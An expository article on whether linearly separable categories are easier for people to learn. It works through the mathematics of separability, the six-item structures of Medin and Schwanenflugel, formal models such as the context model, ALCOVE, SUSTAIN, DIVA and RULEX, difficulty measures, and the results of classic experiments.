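# Linear separability and human category learning

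## What linear separability is and why it was expected to matter

Two categories are linearly separable (LS) if their items can be sorted without error by giving each feature a fixed number of points, positive or negative, and checking whether an item's total passes a fixed threshold. If no choice of points and threshold works, the categories are non-linearly separable (NLS). For example, if a country suspends driving licences at twelve penalty points, the suspended licences and the rest are LS. The "on" and "off" states of a hallway light with a switch at each end are NLS, because the light is on when exactly one switch is up, and no choice of points for the switches gives that result.

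The idea comes from the mathematics of pattern recognition. It interested psychologists because a leading theory of categories in the 1970s implied that people add up features in roughly this way, and so should find LS categories easier to learn than NLS ones. Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, tested this prediction in four experiments and found no evidence that separability is a major constraint on human classification. Later work did not settle the matter. Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, list studies that found NLS categories easier, harder or no different to learn.

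### The definition

Write each item as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each stimulus dimension, that is, for each property on which the items vary, such as size or colour. Categories A and B are LS if there are weights w = (w₁, …, wₙ) and a threshold t such that

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t for every item in A, and w·x ≤ t for every item in B.

Linear separability can also be described geometrically, with each item as a point in space. The convex hull of a category is the region that contains its points and every weighted average of them (in two dimensions, the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points). Two finite categories are LS exactly when their hulls do not overlap. It is easy to show that the hulls of LS categories cannot overlap. The score of a weighted average of items is the same weighted average of their scores, so if every item of A scores above t,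 so does every point in A's hull. Likewise, if every item of B scores t or less, so does every point in B's hull. No point can therefore be in both hulls.

Rosedahl and Ashby define the term slightly more broadly. They call categories linearly separable if a linear rule gives the best achievable performance, which may be imperfect when categories overlap. When categories do not overlap, the best performance is perfect sorting, so the two definitions agree.

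The hallway light is an instance of exclusive-or (XOR), the simplest NLS structure. There are two features, each present (1) or absent (0). The members are 10 and 01, the non-members 00 and 11. A weighted sum would have to meet four conditions:

- for 10, w₁ > t
- for 01, w₂ > t
- for 00, 0 ≤ t
- for 11, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The first two add up to w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t ≥ 0, 2t ≥ t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. In the picture, the midpoint between 10 and 01 is also the midpoint between 00 and 11, so the hulls cross. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, set out the same four inequalities for XOR's complement, the rule "both or neither". They classed both rules as order 2, meaning that at least one term in the sum must depend on two features together.

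With two binary features, only XOR and its complement are not linearly separable (NLS) among the 16 possible yes/no rules. With three features, 152 of the 256 rules are NLS, and with four, 63,654 of the 65,536 are. Most possible rules on three or more features are therefore NLS, but this does not show that most everyday categories are.

### Two structures with six items

Experimenters usually want something richer than XOR. A much-cited pair of structures comes from Medin and Schwanenflugel's fourth experiment, and Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, used it again in a larger replication. The items in the replication were squares or triangles, large or small, black or white, so three digits describe each one. If 1 stands for triangle, large and black, then 100 is a small white triangle. (The experimenters varied which physical feature went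 with which digit from one participant to the next.)

| Structure | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| LS | 100, 010, 001 | 011, 101, 110 |
| NLS | 001, 011, 100 | 110, 010, 101 |

Both structures leave out 000 and 111. In the LS structure it is enough to add up the digits and compare the total with 1.5, since every A item has a single 1 and every B item has two. Psychologists know this as a two-out-of-three rule. For the NLS structure no weights will do, and the proof takes two lines:

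- 011 + 100 = 111. Both items are in A, so w·(111) > 2t.
- 101 + 010 = 111. Both items are in B, so w·(111) ≤ 2t.

Among the four items in the proof, the second and third digits agree in the two A items and differ in the two B items, which is the complement of XOR.

Both structures also require a learner to use all three features to get a perfect score. In each, any one digit alone sorts four of the six items correctly, and no pair of digits sorts all six.

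### Similarity within and between categories

A third pair of categories, A = 000, 001, 010 and B = 111, 110, 101, is also LS, but the first digit alone is enough to tell A from B, and the items within each category look much alike. If people learned this pair faster than the NLS structure above, it would be unclear whether separability had helped them. A fair comparison has to hold such advantages constant, usually by matching the structures on similarity.

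The additive similarity of two items is the number of features they share. The structure ratio is the average similarity within categories divided by the average similarity between them. Levering and colleagues interpret a ratio of 1 as no coherence, meaning that items are as similar to the other category as to their own, and a ratio of 2 as strong family resemblance. For the NLS structure, the features that each A item shares with every item are as follows.

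| | 001 (A) | 011 (A) | 100 (A) | 110 (B) | 010 (B) | 101 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 (A) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 011 (A) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 (A) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The nine entries on the left sum to 15, so the average similarity within A is 15/9, as it is within B. The nine on the right sum to 12, so the average between the categories is 12/9. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity is therefore 15/12, or 1.25. In the LS structure, each item shares three features with itself and one with each of the other two items in its category, for a total of 5 per item and 15 overall. It shares no features with one item in the other category and two with each of the remaining two, for a total of 4 per item and 12 overall. The ratio is again 1.25. For the third pair, where the first digit determines the category, the ratio is 19/8, or about 2.4.

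These figures count each item's match with itself. Without the self-matches, the average within categories falls to 1 and the ratio to 0.75 in both structures. The structures are still equal on these measures, but a ratio below 1 means that a member of either category shares fewer features, on average, with the other members of its own category than with the members of the other category. By everyday standards, these categories are badly formed. Smith, Murray and Minda (1997), in *Straight talk about linear separability*, complained that research on the subject had mainly sampled poorly differentiated categories with few members.

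The two structures match only on averages. In the LS structure, no two members of the same category differ in just one feature, but six pairs of items from different categories do. In the NLS structure, two such pairs are within categories and four are between them. The two structures are therefore not equivalent under a theory that gives close resemblances more weight than distant ones.

### How experimenters measure difficulty

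In a typical experiment, a participant sees one item, assigns it to one of two categories and immediately learns whether the answer was right. In Levering and colleagues' experiment, a block was one pass through all six items, and each person completed 25 blocks, or 150 decisions. When items vary continuously, a block is a run of trials. Rosedahl and Ashby used twelve blocks of 50 trials, with discs whose stripes varied in width and angle.

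Difficulty can then mean the total number of errors, the proportion of correct answers in each block, or the number of trials people need to reach a criterion, such as two consecutive blocks without a mistake. Luck affects the last measure most. A participant who has learned four of the six items and guesses at the other two will complete one block in four without an error on average, and has a better than even chance of completing two in a row within 18 blocks. An experimenter who stops there and counts all later trials as correct will credit that person with knowledge they do not have. Levering and colleagues dropped the criterion for this reason, and added a final test without feedback in which participants classified all eight possible items and rated how typical each one was.

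Accuracy can also mislead. Someone who uses only one feature scores 67% on either structure, so a group average near 67% is weak evidence that anyone has learned the categories as wholes. Comparing the two structures then also provides little evidence about separability, because a one-feature rule works equally well on both.

### Reasons to expect an LS advantage

The perceptron, a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold, so it can represent only LS categories. It learns these categories reliably. It changes its weights only after a mistake, by adding the misclassified item to them or subtracting it from them, and Novikoff proved in 1962 that there is an upper limit on the number of mistakes. The lecture notes *Perceptrons* (2024) give this limit as R²/γ², where R is the length of the longest item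 vector and γ is the margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest item.

For the LS structure, coding the features as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 lets a boundary with equal weights run through the origin. Then R is √3 and γ is 1/√3, so the perceptron makes at most nine mistakes before it classifies every item correctly. For the NLS structure, no weights classify every item correctly, so the perceptron keeps making mistakes for as long as training lasts. Minsky and Papert (1968), in *Linear Separation and Learning*, contrasted the perceptron with a procedure that stores every item it is given, which works for any data but may need far more memory.

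A machine's limits are relevant to people only if people learn as the machine does, and some psychologists proposed something close to that. In *Causal Models and the Acquisition of Category Structure*, Waldmann, Holyoak and Fratianne (1995) describe Gluck and Bower's 1988 proposal that a network of this kind could serve as a model of human categorization, with inputs for cues, such as a patient's symptoms, and outputs for responses, such as diagnoses. A person who learned this way would never master XOR. To get around the limit, Gluck and Bower added inputs for combinations of features.

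The older reason came from prototype theory. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues argued that most everyday categories have no defining features, only characteristic ones. Flying is characteristic of birds, for example, but penguins are birds and can't fly. On a prototype model, people form an impression of a category's average or typical member and compare new items with it. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, placed prototype theory in a wider family of "independent cue" models. In these models, every feature supplies some evidence for one category or the other, and the learner weights each piece of evidence by the importance of its dimension and adds the results, which is the psychological equivalent of the rule w·x > t.

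Geometry leads to the same place. Let a and b be the averages of the two categories. An item x is nearer to a than to b when |x − a|² < |x − b|². Multiply out both sides and the |x|² terms cancel, which leaves

2(a − b)·x > |a|² − |b|².

This is a linear rule with weights 2(a − b), as Minsky and Papert pointed out when they compared sorting by the nearest "typical" point with the perceptron's weighted sum. The rule correctly sorts all six items in the LS structure. In the NLS structure, the averages are (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) for A and (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) for B, and the rule puts 100 and 101 in the wrong categories. Items like these, which resemble the other category's typical member more than their own category's, are called exception items. If people rely on averages, they should keep making errors on exception items, and they should take longer to learn NLS categories or never learn them. Exemplar models, in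 which people compare an item with stored members of each category, do not predict this.

### Linear directions in neural networks

The same formula appears in research on the inner workings of neural networks. Modern networks have layers of units between input and output, and the activities of the units in a layer can be treated as coordinates, so that each input becomes a point h in an activation space, often one with thousands of dimensions. A linear direction for a concept is a vector v in this space for which v·h increases with how strongly the input shows the concept, such as how positive a sentence's tone is. Researchers often look for a concept by training a linear probe, a classifier that fits weights and a threshold to the activations of labelled examples. If the probe also sorts new inputs well, the concept is LS in activation space, or nearly so. A concept can be LS there without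 being LS in the input. For example, XOR becomes separable if a layer supplies the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ exceeds ½ exactly when one of the two features is present. Anyone who hopes to teach people a concept taken from a network needs to know whether its linear direction gives any reason to think that people will find it easy. That depends on whether people represent the items in a space at all like the network's, and on whether separability helps people in the first place.

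## What models of category learning predict

Many theories of category learning are formal models that take a list of items and return the probability that a learner will put each one in category A. Researchers can use such a model to calculate how hard the two six-item structures should be before anyone runs an experiment. Models that add up evidence from separate features predict that the LS structure is easier to learn, while several models in which features interact predict that the NLS structure is easier.

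### Prototype models

When features have only two values, a prototype model can treat the item with the most common value on each dimension as the category's typical member. Medin and Schaffer preferred the most common value to the average for properties such as colour, because people who have seen red and blue items do not act as if they had seen purple ones.

In each position of the LS structure, two of the three A items have a 0. The typical A item is therefore 000 and the typical B item is 111, although neither appears in training. Every A item differs from 000 in one digit and from 111 in two, and the reverse is true for B items. A learner who assigns each item to the category with the nearer typical item gets all six right.

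In the NLS structure the same procedure gives 001 for A and 110 for B, both of which are training items.

| Item | Category | Mismatches with 001 | Mismatches with 110 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | A | 0 | 3 | A |
| 011 | A | 1 | 2 | A |
| 100 | A | 2 | 1 | B (wrong) |
| 110 | B | 3 | 0 | B |
| 010 | B | 2 | 1 | B |
| 101 | B | 1 | 2 | A (wrong) |

The two errors are the exception items. Paying more attention to some dimensions than to others cannot remove both errors. Suppose mismatches on the three digits have nonnegative weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Classifying 100 correctly requires w₁ + w₃ < w₂, and classifying 101 correctly requires w₂ + w₃ < w₁. Adding the two inequalities gives 2w₃ < 0, which is impossible.

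Average-distance models, which Medin and Schaffer counted among the independent-cue models, also fail on the NLS structure. In these models, people remember every example, compare a new item with all of them, and choose the category with the smaller average distance. Item 100, an A item, shares an average of 4/3 features with the A items, even counting its match with itself, and 5/3 with the B items, so the model puts it in B, as the prototype model does. Both models fail because they add matches across features, so an exemplar model has to combine matches in some other way to succeed.

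### The context model

Medin and Schaffer's context model multiplies them. If two items differ on a dimension, their similarity on that dimension is a number s between 0 and 1. If they match, it is 1. Their overall similarity is the product over all dimensions, so when the dimensions are equally noticeable, one mismatch leaves a similarity of s, two leave s² and three leave s³. The probability of answering A is

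(summed similarity to the stored A items) ÷ (summed similarity to all the stored items).

If s = 0.3, one, two and three mismatches give similarities of 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027. In the LS structure, item 100 matches itself and has two mismatches with each of the other A items, so its total similarity to category A is 1 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.18. It has one mismatch with two of the B items and three with the third, so its total similarity to category B is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.627. The probability of a correct answer is 1.18/(1.18 + 0.627), or about 0.65. This probability is the same for the other five items because they have the same pattern of mismatches.

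In the NLS structure the items differ:

- For 001, similarity to A is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 1.39 and similarity to B is 0.027 + 0.09 + 0.3 = 0.417. The probability is 1.39/1.807, or 0.77.
- For 011, similarity to A is 1 + 0.3 + 0.027 = 1.327 and similarity to B is 0.09 + 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.48, which gives 0.73.
- For 100, similarity to A is 1 + 0.09 + 0.027 = 1.117 and similarity to B is 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.3 = 0.69, which gives 0.62.

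The B items 110, 010 and 101 mirror these three, so the average for the structure is 0.71. The prototype model can use the same formula, with the two typical members in place of the stored items. The models give the following probabilities of a correct answer.

| Items | Context model | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| LS, all six | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| NLS, typical items 001 and 110 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| NLS, 011 and 010 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
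| NLS, exception items 100 and 101 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| NLS, average | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The context model reverses the order because multiplying similarities gives close neighbours more weight. Medin and Schaffer compared an item that has one near neighbour in its category (one mismatch) and one distant one (three mismatches) with an item that has two neighbours at a middling distance (two mismatches each). Both items have four mismatches, so an additive model gives them equal similarity. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by s, the first item's total is s + s³ and the second's is 2s². The first is always larger, by s(1 − s)². At s = 0.3, the totals are 0.327 and 0.18. The NLS item 011 has the first arrangement, and every LS item has the second.

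Medin and Schaffer also argued for the multiplicative rule from everyday concepts. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody concludes that it is one, because a single difference (it is not alive) outweighs all the matches. Multiplying similarities captures this because one value close to zero brings the whole product close to zero, whereas adding them would still count the remaining matches in full.

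As long as the dimensions are equally noticeable, the average probability is higher for the NLS structure at every value of s between 0 and 1, not only at 0.3. The difference is small, peaking at just under six percentage points near s = 0.2. It shrinks to zero as s approaches 0, where the learner confuses no two items, or 1, where the learner cannot tell any of them apart.

The context model also predicts that exception items are harder than the rest, so slow learning of those items is poor evidence for prototypes. For 100, it predicts A more often than B only if 1 + s³ is greater than 2s, which holds up to s ≈ 0.62. Above that value, it gets the exception items wrong more often than right. Medin and Schaffer represented forgetting as a rise in s, so someone who has learned the structure and half forgotten it could make the same errors as someone who only ever learned the typical members.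 The models differ in what they predict practice can achieve. If people come to tell the items apart perfectly, s falls towards 0 and the context model classifies everything correctly, whereas the prototype model gets the exception items wrong every time.

For the LS structure, both models predict performance on 000 and 111, which learners never see in training. On the prototype model, these should be the easiest items of all. On the context model, 000 has one mismatch with each A item and two with each B item, so the probability of answering A is 0.9/1.17, or 0.77. This is higher than the 0.65 for studied items, and the order is the same for every s between 0 and 1. A final test that includes 000 and 111 can therefore check both models at once.

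These probabilities apply to someone who has already stored the items. Medin and Schaffer conceded that they had not specified how people learn and store items, and they inferred ease of learning from the strength of the evidence for each item. Network models do specify this process, because they change a little after every trial.

### Networks with and without a hidden layer

Gluck and Bower's 1988 network has a single layer of adjustable weights between cues and responses, and after each trial it changes them in proportion to the error in its output. The output is a weighted sum of the digits plus a constant. The A items 011 and 100 have the same sum in each digit position as the B items 010 and 101, so the two pairs always have the same total output. Training therefore cannot make the output high for both A items and low for both B items.

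The final weights from such training can be calculated. Suppose the digits are coded as +1 and −1, and the target output is +1 for A and −1 for B. For the LS structure, weights of −1 on every digit produce the targets exactly. For the NLS structure, the weights with the smallest squared error are −½, −½ and 0. They give the right output for the typical items 001 and 110, and an output of exactly 0 for the other four. A learner of this kind would classify two items correctly and guess on the other four, whereas the prototype model gets four right and two wrong.

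Each of Gluck and Bower's added inputs, called configural cues, is active only when a particular combination of features is present. For the NLS structure, the network needs only an added input g that is 1 when the second and third digits agree and 0 otherwise (or two inputs, one for each way of agreeing). With digits of 0 and 1, the score 2g − x₁ − x₂ is then 0, 1 and 1 for the three A items and −2, −1 and −1 for the B items, so any threshold between −1 and 0 separates the categories. They are therefore LS in the enlarged set of inputs, and the learning rule stays the same.

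Such a network no longer predicts that LS categories are easier. In a classic 1961 experiment, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins divided all eight combinations of three binary features into two groups of four in six different ways. Their Type II, which is NLS, is XOR on two features with an irrelevant third. Their Type IV, which is LS, is the two-out-of-three rule. People learned Type II faster. According to Waldmann and colleagues, the configural-cue model ranks the two types correctly, at least for the level that learning finally reaches.

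The drawback is that the number of inputs grows rapidly with the number of features. With one input for each feature and one for each combination, three features need 7 inputs, ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million. Gluck and two colleagues therefore proposed in 1989 to limit combinations to pairs, which reduces the number for twenty features to 210. Waldmann and colleagues object that people can learn to classify items by combinations of at least three features, so a model limited to pairs mispredicts what people can learn.

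A network with a hidden layer between input and output learns the combinations it needs during training, instead of having them chosen in advance. It usually learns by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Such networks can represent NLS categories, but the complaint against standard backpropagation is that it learns them too slowly. When the psychologist John Kruschke simulated learning with several of these networks in 1992, they had more trouble with NLS categories than with LS ones. His *Human Category Learning* (1993) lists three faults of the standard method: it is too sensitive to linear boundaries, it does not attend selectively to dimensions as people do, and it abruptly forgets old associations when it learns new items.

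The network's sensitivity to linear separability comes from its hidden units. Each one computes a weighted sum and passes it through an S-shaped curve, so it divides the space of items with a straight boundary. Training normally starts from small weights, and the curve is almost a straight line for small sums, so at first the whole network behaves almost like a single layer. It can learn LS categories in that state. NLS categories require several hidden units to develop different boundaries and the output to combine them. This sensitivity is a fault only in a model of human learning, and only if people don't share it. The evidence that they don't was Medin and Schwanenflugel's failure to find an LS advantage.

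Deeper networks may not have all of these faults. Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, re-examined the fault concerning attention. They used eight rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a line inside them. In one task a single dimension decided the category, and in the other both did. People find the first kind of task easier, but a network with one hidden layer learned both equally fast. A network with three hidden layers learned the one-dimensional task faster, as people do. When the items were realistic faces, a network with one hidden layer also showed this difference. Some of the original criticism therefore applied to small networks with very simple inputs. But both rectangle tasks were linearly separable, one with a vertical or horizontal boundary and the other with a diagonal one, so the study does not address the criticism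 about linear boundaries.

### ALCOVE

Kruschke's alternative still learns from errors but uses different hidden units. *ALCOVE* describes the model as having one hidden unit for each training item, which responds to inputs near that item. A trial has four steps.

1. The network receives an item x as a position on each dimension. Each dimension i has an attention strength αᵢ.
2. The unit for stored item h becomes active to the degree exp(−c × Σ αᵢ|hᵢ − xᵢ|), where c sets how fast the response falls off with distance.
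3. Each unit passes its activity to the categories through association weights, which can be positive or negative. The category with the larger total is the more likely response.
4. After feedback, the network adjusts the association weights and the attention strengths in whatever direction reduces the squared error.

The exponential in the second step links ALCOVE to the context model. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so with digits of 0 and 1, each mismatch multiplies the activity by exp(−cαᵢ). This factor is Medin and Schaffer's s, except that learning can change its value. More attention to a dimension makes s smaller for mismatches on that dimension.

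A single pass through the six items shows how ALCOVE implies an NLS advantage. Suppose s is 0.3, attention is held equal, the association weights start at zero, and all the errors are calculated before any weight changes. Each item's unit then acquires a weight proportional to its total similarity to the A items minus its total similarity to the B items. When the items are next presented, their support for the correct category, in units of the learning rate, is 0.31 for every LS item. For the NLS structure it averages 0.62, with 1.03 for the typical items, 0.77 for 011 and 010, and only 0.04 for the exceptions. In the LS structure, every item has two near neighbours in the other category and none in its own, so learning each item partly undoes the learning of others. With enough passes, the network can learn all the items in both structures.

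Attention changes ALCOVE's predictions for other categories. If four items sit at the corners of a square, with the two on the left in one category and the two on the right in the other, ALCOVE learns to attend to the horizontal dimension and ignore the vertical one. This brings items of the same category closer together and moves the categories apart. In XOR, where each diagonal pair forms a category, the model needs both dimensions. People find the left–right division easier than XOR. Kruschke attributes this to the number of relevant dimensions, in which case linear separability isn't needed to explain the difference.

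ALCOVE can stretch or shrink the space only along the given dimensions, not along a diagonal, so it predicts that a diagonal boundary will take longer to learn than a vertical one, although both are straight. Kruschke reports that people also take longer to learn the diagonal boundary. In the six-item LS structure, the boundary cuts diagonally across all three dimensions and the learner needs all three, so in ALCOVE this structure has none of the advantage of a one-dimensional LS rule.

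### SUSTAIN and DIVA

Critics of exemplar models doubt that people store every item they see. In *SUSTAIN*, Love, Medin and Gureckis describe a network of the same name that stores clusters instead. It starts with a simple solution and adds a cluster when a surprising event contradicts it, for example when someone who has grouped a bat with the birds learns that it is a mammal. The first item becomes the first cluster. Each later item goes to the cluster it resembles most, with the dimensions weighted by attention. If that cluster leads to the right label, its centre moves towards the new item; otherwise, SUSTAIN creates a new cluster at the item's position. A category can end up as one cluster, in effect a prototype, or as one cluster for each item, in effect a set of exemplars.

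Levering and colleagues found that SUSTAIN tends to form a cluster of two items in both six-item structures, but a much better one in the NLS structure. There, the A items 001 and 011 agree on two digits and form the cluster 0?1, where ? marks a digit that varies. No B item fits this cluster. The B items 110 and 010 form the cluster ?10, which no A item fits, and each exception item can have its own cluster. In the LS structure, any two A items agree on only one digit. For example, 100 and 010 form the cluster ??0, which the B item 110 also fits. (Levering and colleagues count two such B items, but only 110 ends in 0.) The cluster will therefore attract an item with the wrong label, so SUSTAIN implies slower learning of the LS structure.

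DIVA, which Kenneth Kurtz introduced in 2007, is an autoencoder, a network that recodes an item in a hidden layer and then reconstructs the item's features from that code. It stores no points of either kind. All categories share the hidden layer, but each has its own set of outputs. When the feedback is "A", backpropagation trains the A outputs to reproduce the item. To classify an item, DIVA compares how well each set of outputs reproduces it and favours the category with the smaller error. It also gives extra weight to features on which the categories' reconstructions differ.

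DIVA learns a category easily if its members' features are easy to predict from one another. In category A of the NLS structure (001, 011, 100), the first and third digits always differ, so each determines the other. In category B (110, 010, 101), the same is true of the second and third digits. In the LS structure, no digit fully determines another within a category. Levering and colleagues describe the same contrast in terms of the hidden layer. To reproduce a feature, the network has to give similar codes to the items that share it. In the LS structure, two items that share a digit always differ on both of the others. In NLS category A, the items that share the first or third digit differ on only one other. This makes the NLS recoding easier to find, so DIVA, like ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, implies an NLS advantage.

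People could also learn the NLS structure from these within-category regularities. The exception item 100 has A's regularity (its first and third digits differ) but not B's (its second and third digits agree), so it is clearly an A item. The typical item 001 has both regularities, so it is ambiguous. Someone who relied only on these relations would find the exception items easy and the typical items hard, the opposite of what prototype and exemplar models imply.

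### RULEX

The models described so far contain no explicit rules, but people in these experiments often report looking for one. In *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) proposed that people form simple logical rules and remember occasional exceptions to them. Learning in their model, RULEX, is partly random, so two simulated learners that see the same items can form different rules.

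The simplest kind of rule uses one digit. In both six-item structures, any one-digit rule gets four items right and leaves two to memorize.

| Digit in the rule | LS items to memorize | NLS items to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100, 011 | 100, 010 |
| Second | 010, 101 | 011, 101 |
| Third | 001, 110 | 100, 101 |

If difficulty depends only on the number of memorized items, the two structures should be equally hard. Medin and Schwanenflugel found equal difficulty, and Levering and colleagues list RULEX among the models that this result supported. If difficulty also depends on how much of each item people have to remember, the NLS structure should be easier. Under the NLS rule that a third digit of 1 means A, a learner who has looked at the third digit needs only one more digit to catch an exception, the second if the third is 0 and the first if the third is 1. In the LS structure, the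 learner has to check both remaining digits whichever rule they start with. A rule-based theory's prediction about separability therefore depends on its assumptions about how people store exceptions.

In the table, the NLS exception items 100 and 101 each need memorizing under two of the three rules, 011 and 010 under one, and the typical items under none. If learners choose among the three digits at random, then averaged over many learners the typical items will look easiest and the exceptions hardest, even though no individual has formed a prototype or compared an item with its neighbours. Experimenters therefore have to look at individual patterns of errors to tell these theories apart.

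### Boolean complexity

Two further proposals calculate difficulty directly from the categories, without modeling the learning process. For items with two-valued features, the psychologist Jacob Feldman suggested in 2000 that difficulty increases with Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest formula in "and", "or" and "not" that defines a category. Length is the number of times features appear in the formula. Rosedahl and Ashby give the example of large and small squares that are red or green. If category A contains only the large red square, its formula is "large and red", with a complexity of 2. The formula for XOR is "(large and not red) or (red and not large)", with a complexity of 4. Feldman found that the measure accounted well for differences in difficulty across 41 category structures.

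The definition does not refer to separability. A rule on one feature is LS and has a complexity of 1, but LS rules that need several features can be longer than NLS rules. For the six-item structures, Rosedahl and Ashby give a complexity of 5 for NLS and 8 for LS. With the coding used earlier (1 for triangle, large and black), the NLS category A is "(black and square) or (white and small and triangle)", which contains five feature values.

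Those figures treat 000 and 111 as non-members of A. Learners never see them in training, so a formula could put them in either category. For NLS, "(black and square) or (white and small)" is then enough, with a complexity of 4. For LS, the shortest formula is "(small and square) or (white and (small or square))", with a complexity of 5. The NLS structure is still simpler, but by one feature instead of three, so the predicted advantage is weaker.

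The structures from the 1961 experiment need the same care. Rosedahl and Ashby give Types III, IV and V a complexity of 6 each, although only Type IV is LS. They point out that a later replication found similar error rates for the three types (6.1%, 6.5% and 7.5%). The shortest possible formulas have lengths of 4, 5 and 6, which fit the order of the error rates better than three equal values do, and Type IV is still in the middle.

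Boolean complexity also depends on which terms the formulas can use. "At most one of the three features" is a short phrase, but a formula limited to "and", "or" and "not" has to spell out the combinations, and it becomes very long when there are many features. People who count features could therefore find an additive category much easier than its Boolean complexity suggests.

### The Striatal Difficulty Measure

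Some categories have no useful formula. Rosedahl and Ashby's striped discs, for example, vary continuously in stripe width and angle, and the best rule for sorting them may require a trade-off between the two that people cannot easily put into words. Psychologists call these information-integration categories. Rosedahl and Ashby proposed the Striatal Difficulty Measure for them in 2019. They derived it from a theory that people learn such categories gradually, as they learn a skill, mainly in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

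The measure is the ratio of the similarity between categories to the similarity within them, so a higher value means a harder task. Similarity falls with distance in a way modeled on the responses of neurons in the visual cortex. One free parameter, γ, represents visual noise and the range of stimuli to which each neuron responds. Two pairs of categories with the same ratio should therefore be equally hard to learn, whether the boundary between the categories is straight or curved.

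The six-item structures illustrate the arithmetic, although the measure is not meant for this kind of task. Under additive similarity, both structures have a ratio of 0.8, the inverse of their structure ratio of 1.25. Under the context model's multiplicative similarity with s = 0.3, the ratio is 0.53 for LS and 0.41 for NLS. Two structures can therefore match under one definition of similarity and differ under another, so anyone who uses such a ratio also has to justify the similarity function.

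Unlike Boolean complexity, the Striatal Difficulty Measure is sensitive to variation that doesn't affect the correct answer. If an experimenter stretches two categories parallel to the boundary between them, the best rule and the best possible accuracy stay the same, as does Boolean complexity where it applies. But the members of each category now lie further apart, so similarity within categories falls and the Striatal Difficulty Measure rises.

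Rosedahl and Ashby report that the Striatal Difficulty Measure accounted for 87% of the variation in final accuracy across a range of earlier experiments, but they confine it to information-integration tasks. They argue that Boolean complexity predicts difficulty better in tasks with a simple verbal rule, and that no single measure works for both. Researchers must therefore decide which kind of task people are facing before they choose a measure. The Striatal Difficulty Measure also requires a value for γ, which Rosedahl and Ashby estimated from six earlier studies with the same kind of striped disc. New stimuli would require a new estimate, on dimensions whose units are perceptually comparable. Because the measure gives one number for a whole task, it cannot predict which items people will find hard.

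## Experiments with small categories matched for similarity

Before 1981, the best evidence on separability came from the 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. The lecture notes *Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins* give the example of eight squares and triangles, large or small and black or white. One task put the black items in one category and the white items in the other. Another put black squares and white triangles in one category and white squares and black triangles in the other, which is an XOR of color and shape, with size irrelevant.

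There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight items for category A. They fall into only six types if we count two problems as the same when swapping or relabelling the features turns one into the other.

| Type | Category A | Separable? | Features needed | Structure ratio | Shortest formula | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | LS | 1 | 2.00 | 1 | easiest |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | NLS | 2 | 1.00 | 4 | second |
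| III | 000, 001, 011, 100 | NLS | 3 | 1.40 | 4 | joint third |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | LS | 3 | 1.67 | 5 | joint third |
| V | 001, 011, 100, 111 | NLS | 3 | 1.18 | 6 | joint third |
| VI | 001, 010, 100, 111 | NLS | 3 | 1.00 | 10 | hardest |

If people could learn only LS categories, or always found them easier, they would learn Types I and IV faster than the other four. Type I was the easiest, but people learned Type II faster than Type IV. A learner who adds up separate features would learn Type IV faster, because any one digit is enough to sort six of its eight items correctly, and adding up all three digits is enough to sort every item. In Type II, no single digit helps, because half of the items with a 1 in any given position belong to each category.

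Additive similarity cannot explain this order either, because Type IV has a much higher structure ratio than Type II. The number of relevant features explains it better, since a learner can ignore one feature in Type II but needs all three in Type IV. The 1961 result therefore counts against the idea that separability is a requirement, or that it outweighs everything else. Separability could still have a small effect that was hidden by the difficulty of using an extra feature. Types III, IV and V make a fairer comparison, since each requires all three features. People found them about equally hard, although Type IV, the only LS type of the three, has the highest structure ratio.

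In 2013, Kenneth Kurtz and four colleagues showed that Type II's advantage over Type IV is less general than most modelers had assumed. Across eight experiments, Type II was easier to learn, equally hard or harder, depending on the conditions of learning. They concluded that putting rules into words plays a part. Levering and colleagues, two of whom worked on those experiments, now say only that people sometimes learn XOR quite rapidly. The varying results make Type II's advantage a poor benchmark for models, but they don't support a strict linear separability constraint, because people do learn Type II and a purely additive learner never would.

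### The experiments of 1981

Medin and Schwanenflugel wanted to know whether separability helps when similarity does not favour either structure. In their first two experiments, they used geometric shapes and did not yet fully match the structures on similarity. In Experiment 2, people who learned the NLS categories made significantly fewer errors than people who learned the LS categories. But Levering and colleagues note that the NLS categories in that experiment also had the higher structure ratio, which may be why they were easier.

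Experiments 3 and 4 removed this problem by matching the LS and NLS structures exactly on average similarity, both within and between categories. The items were now photographs of faces that varied in hair colour (dark or light), hair length (long or short) and smile (open or closed). The number of errors did not differ significantly between the two structures in either experiment.

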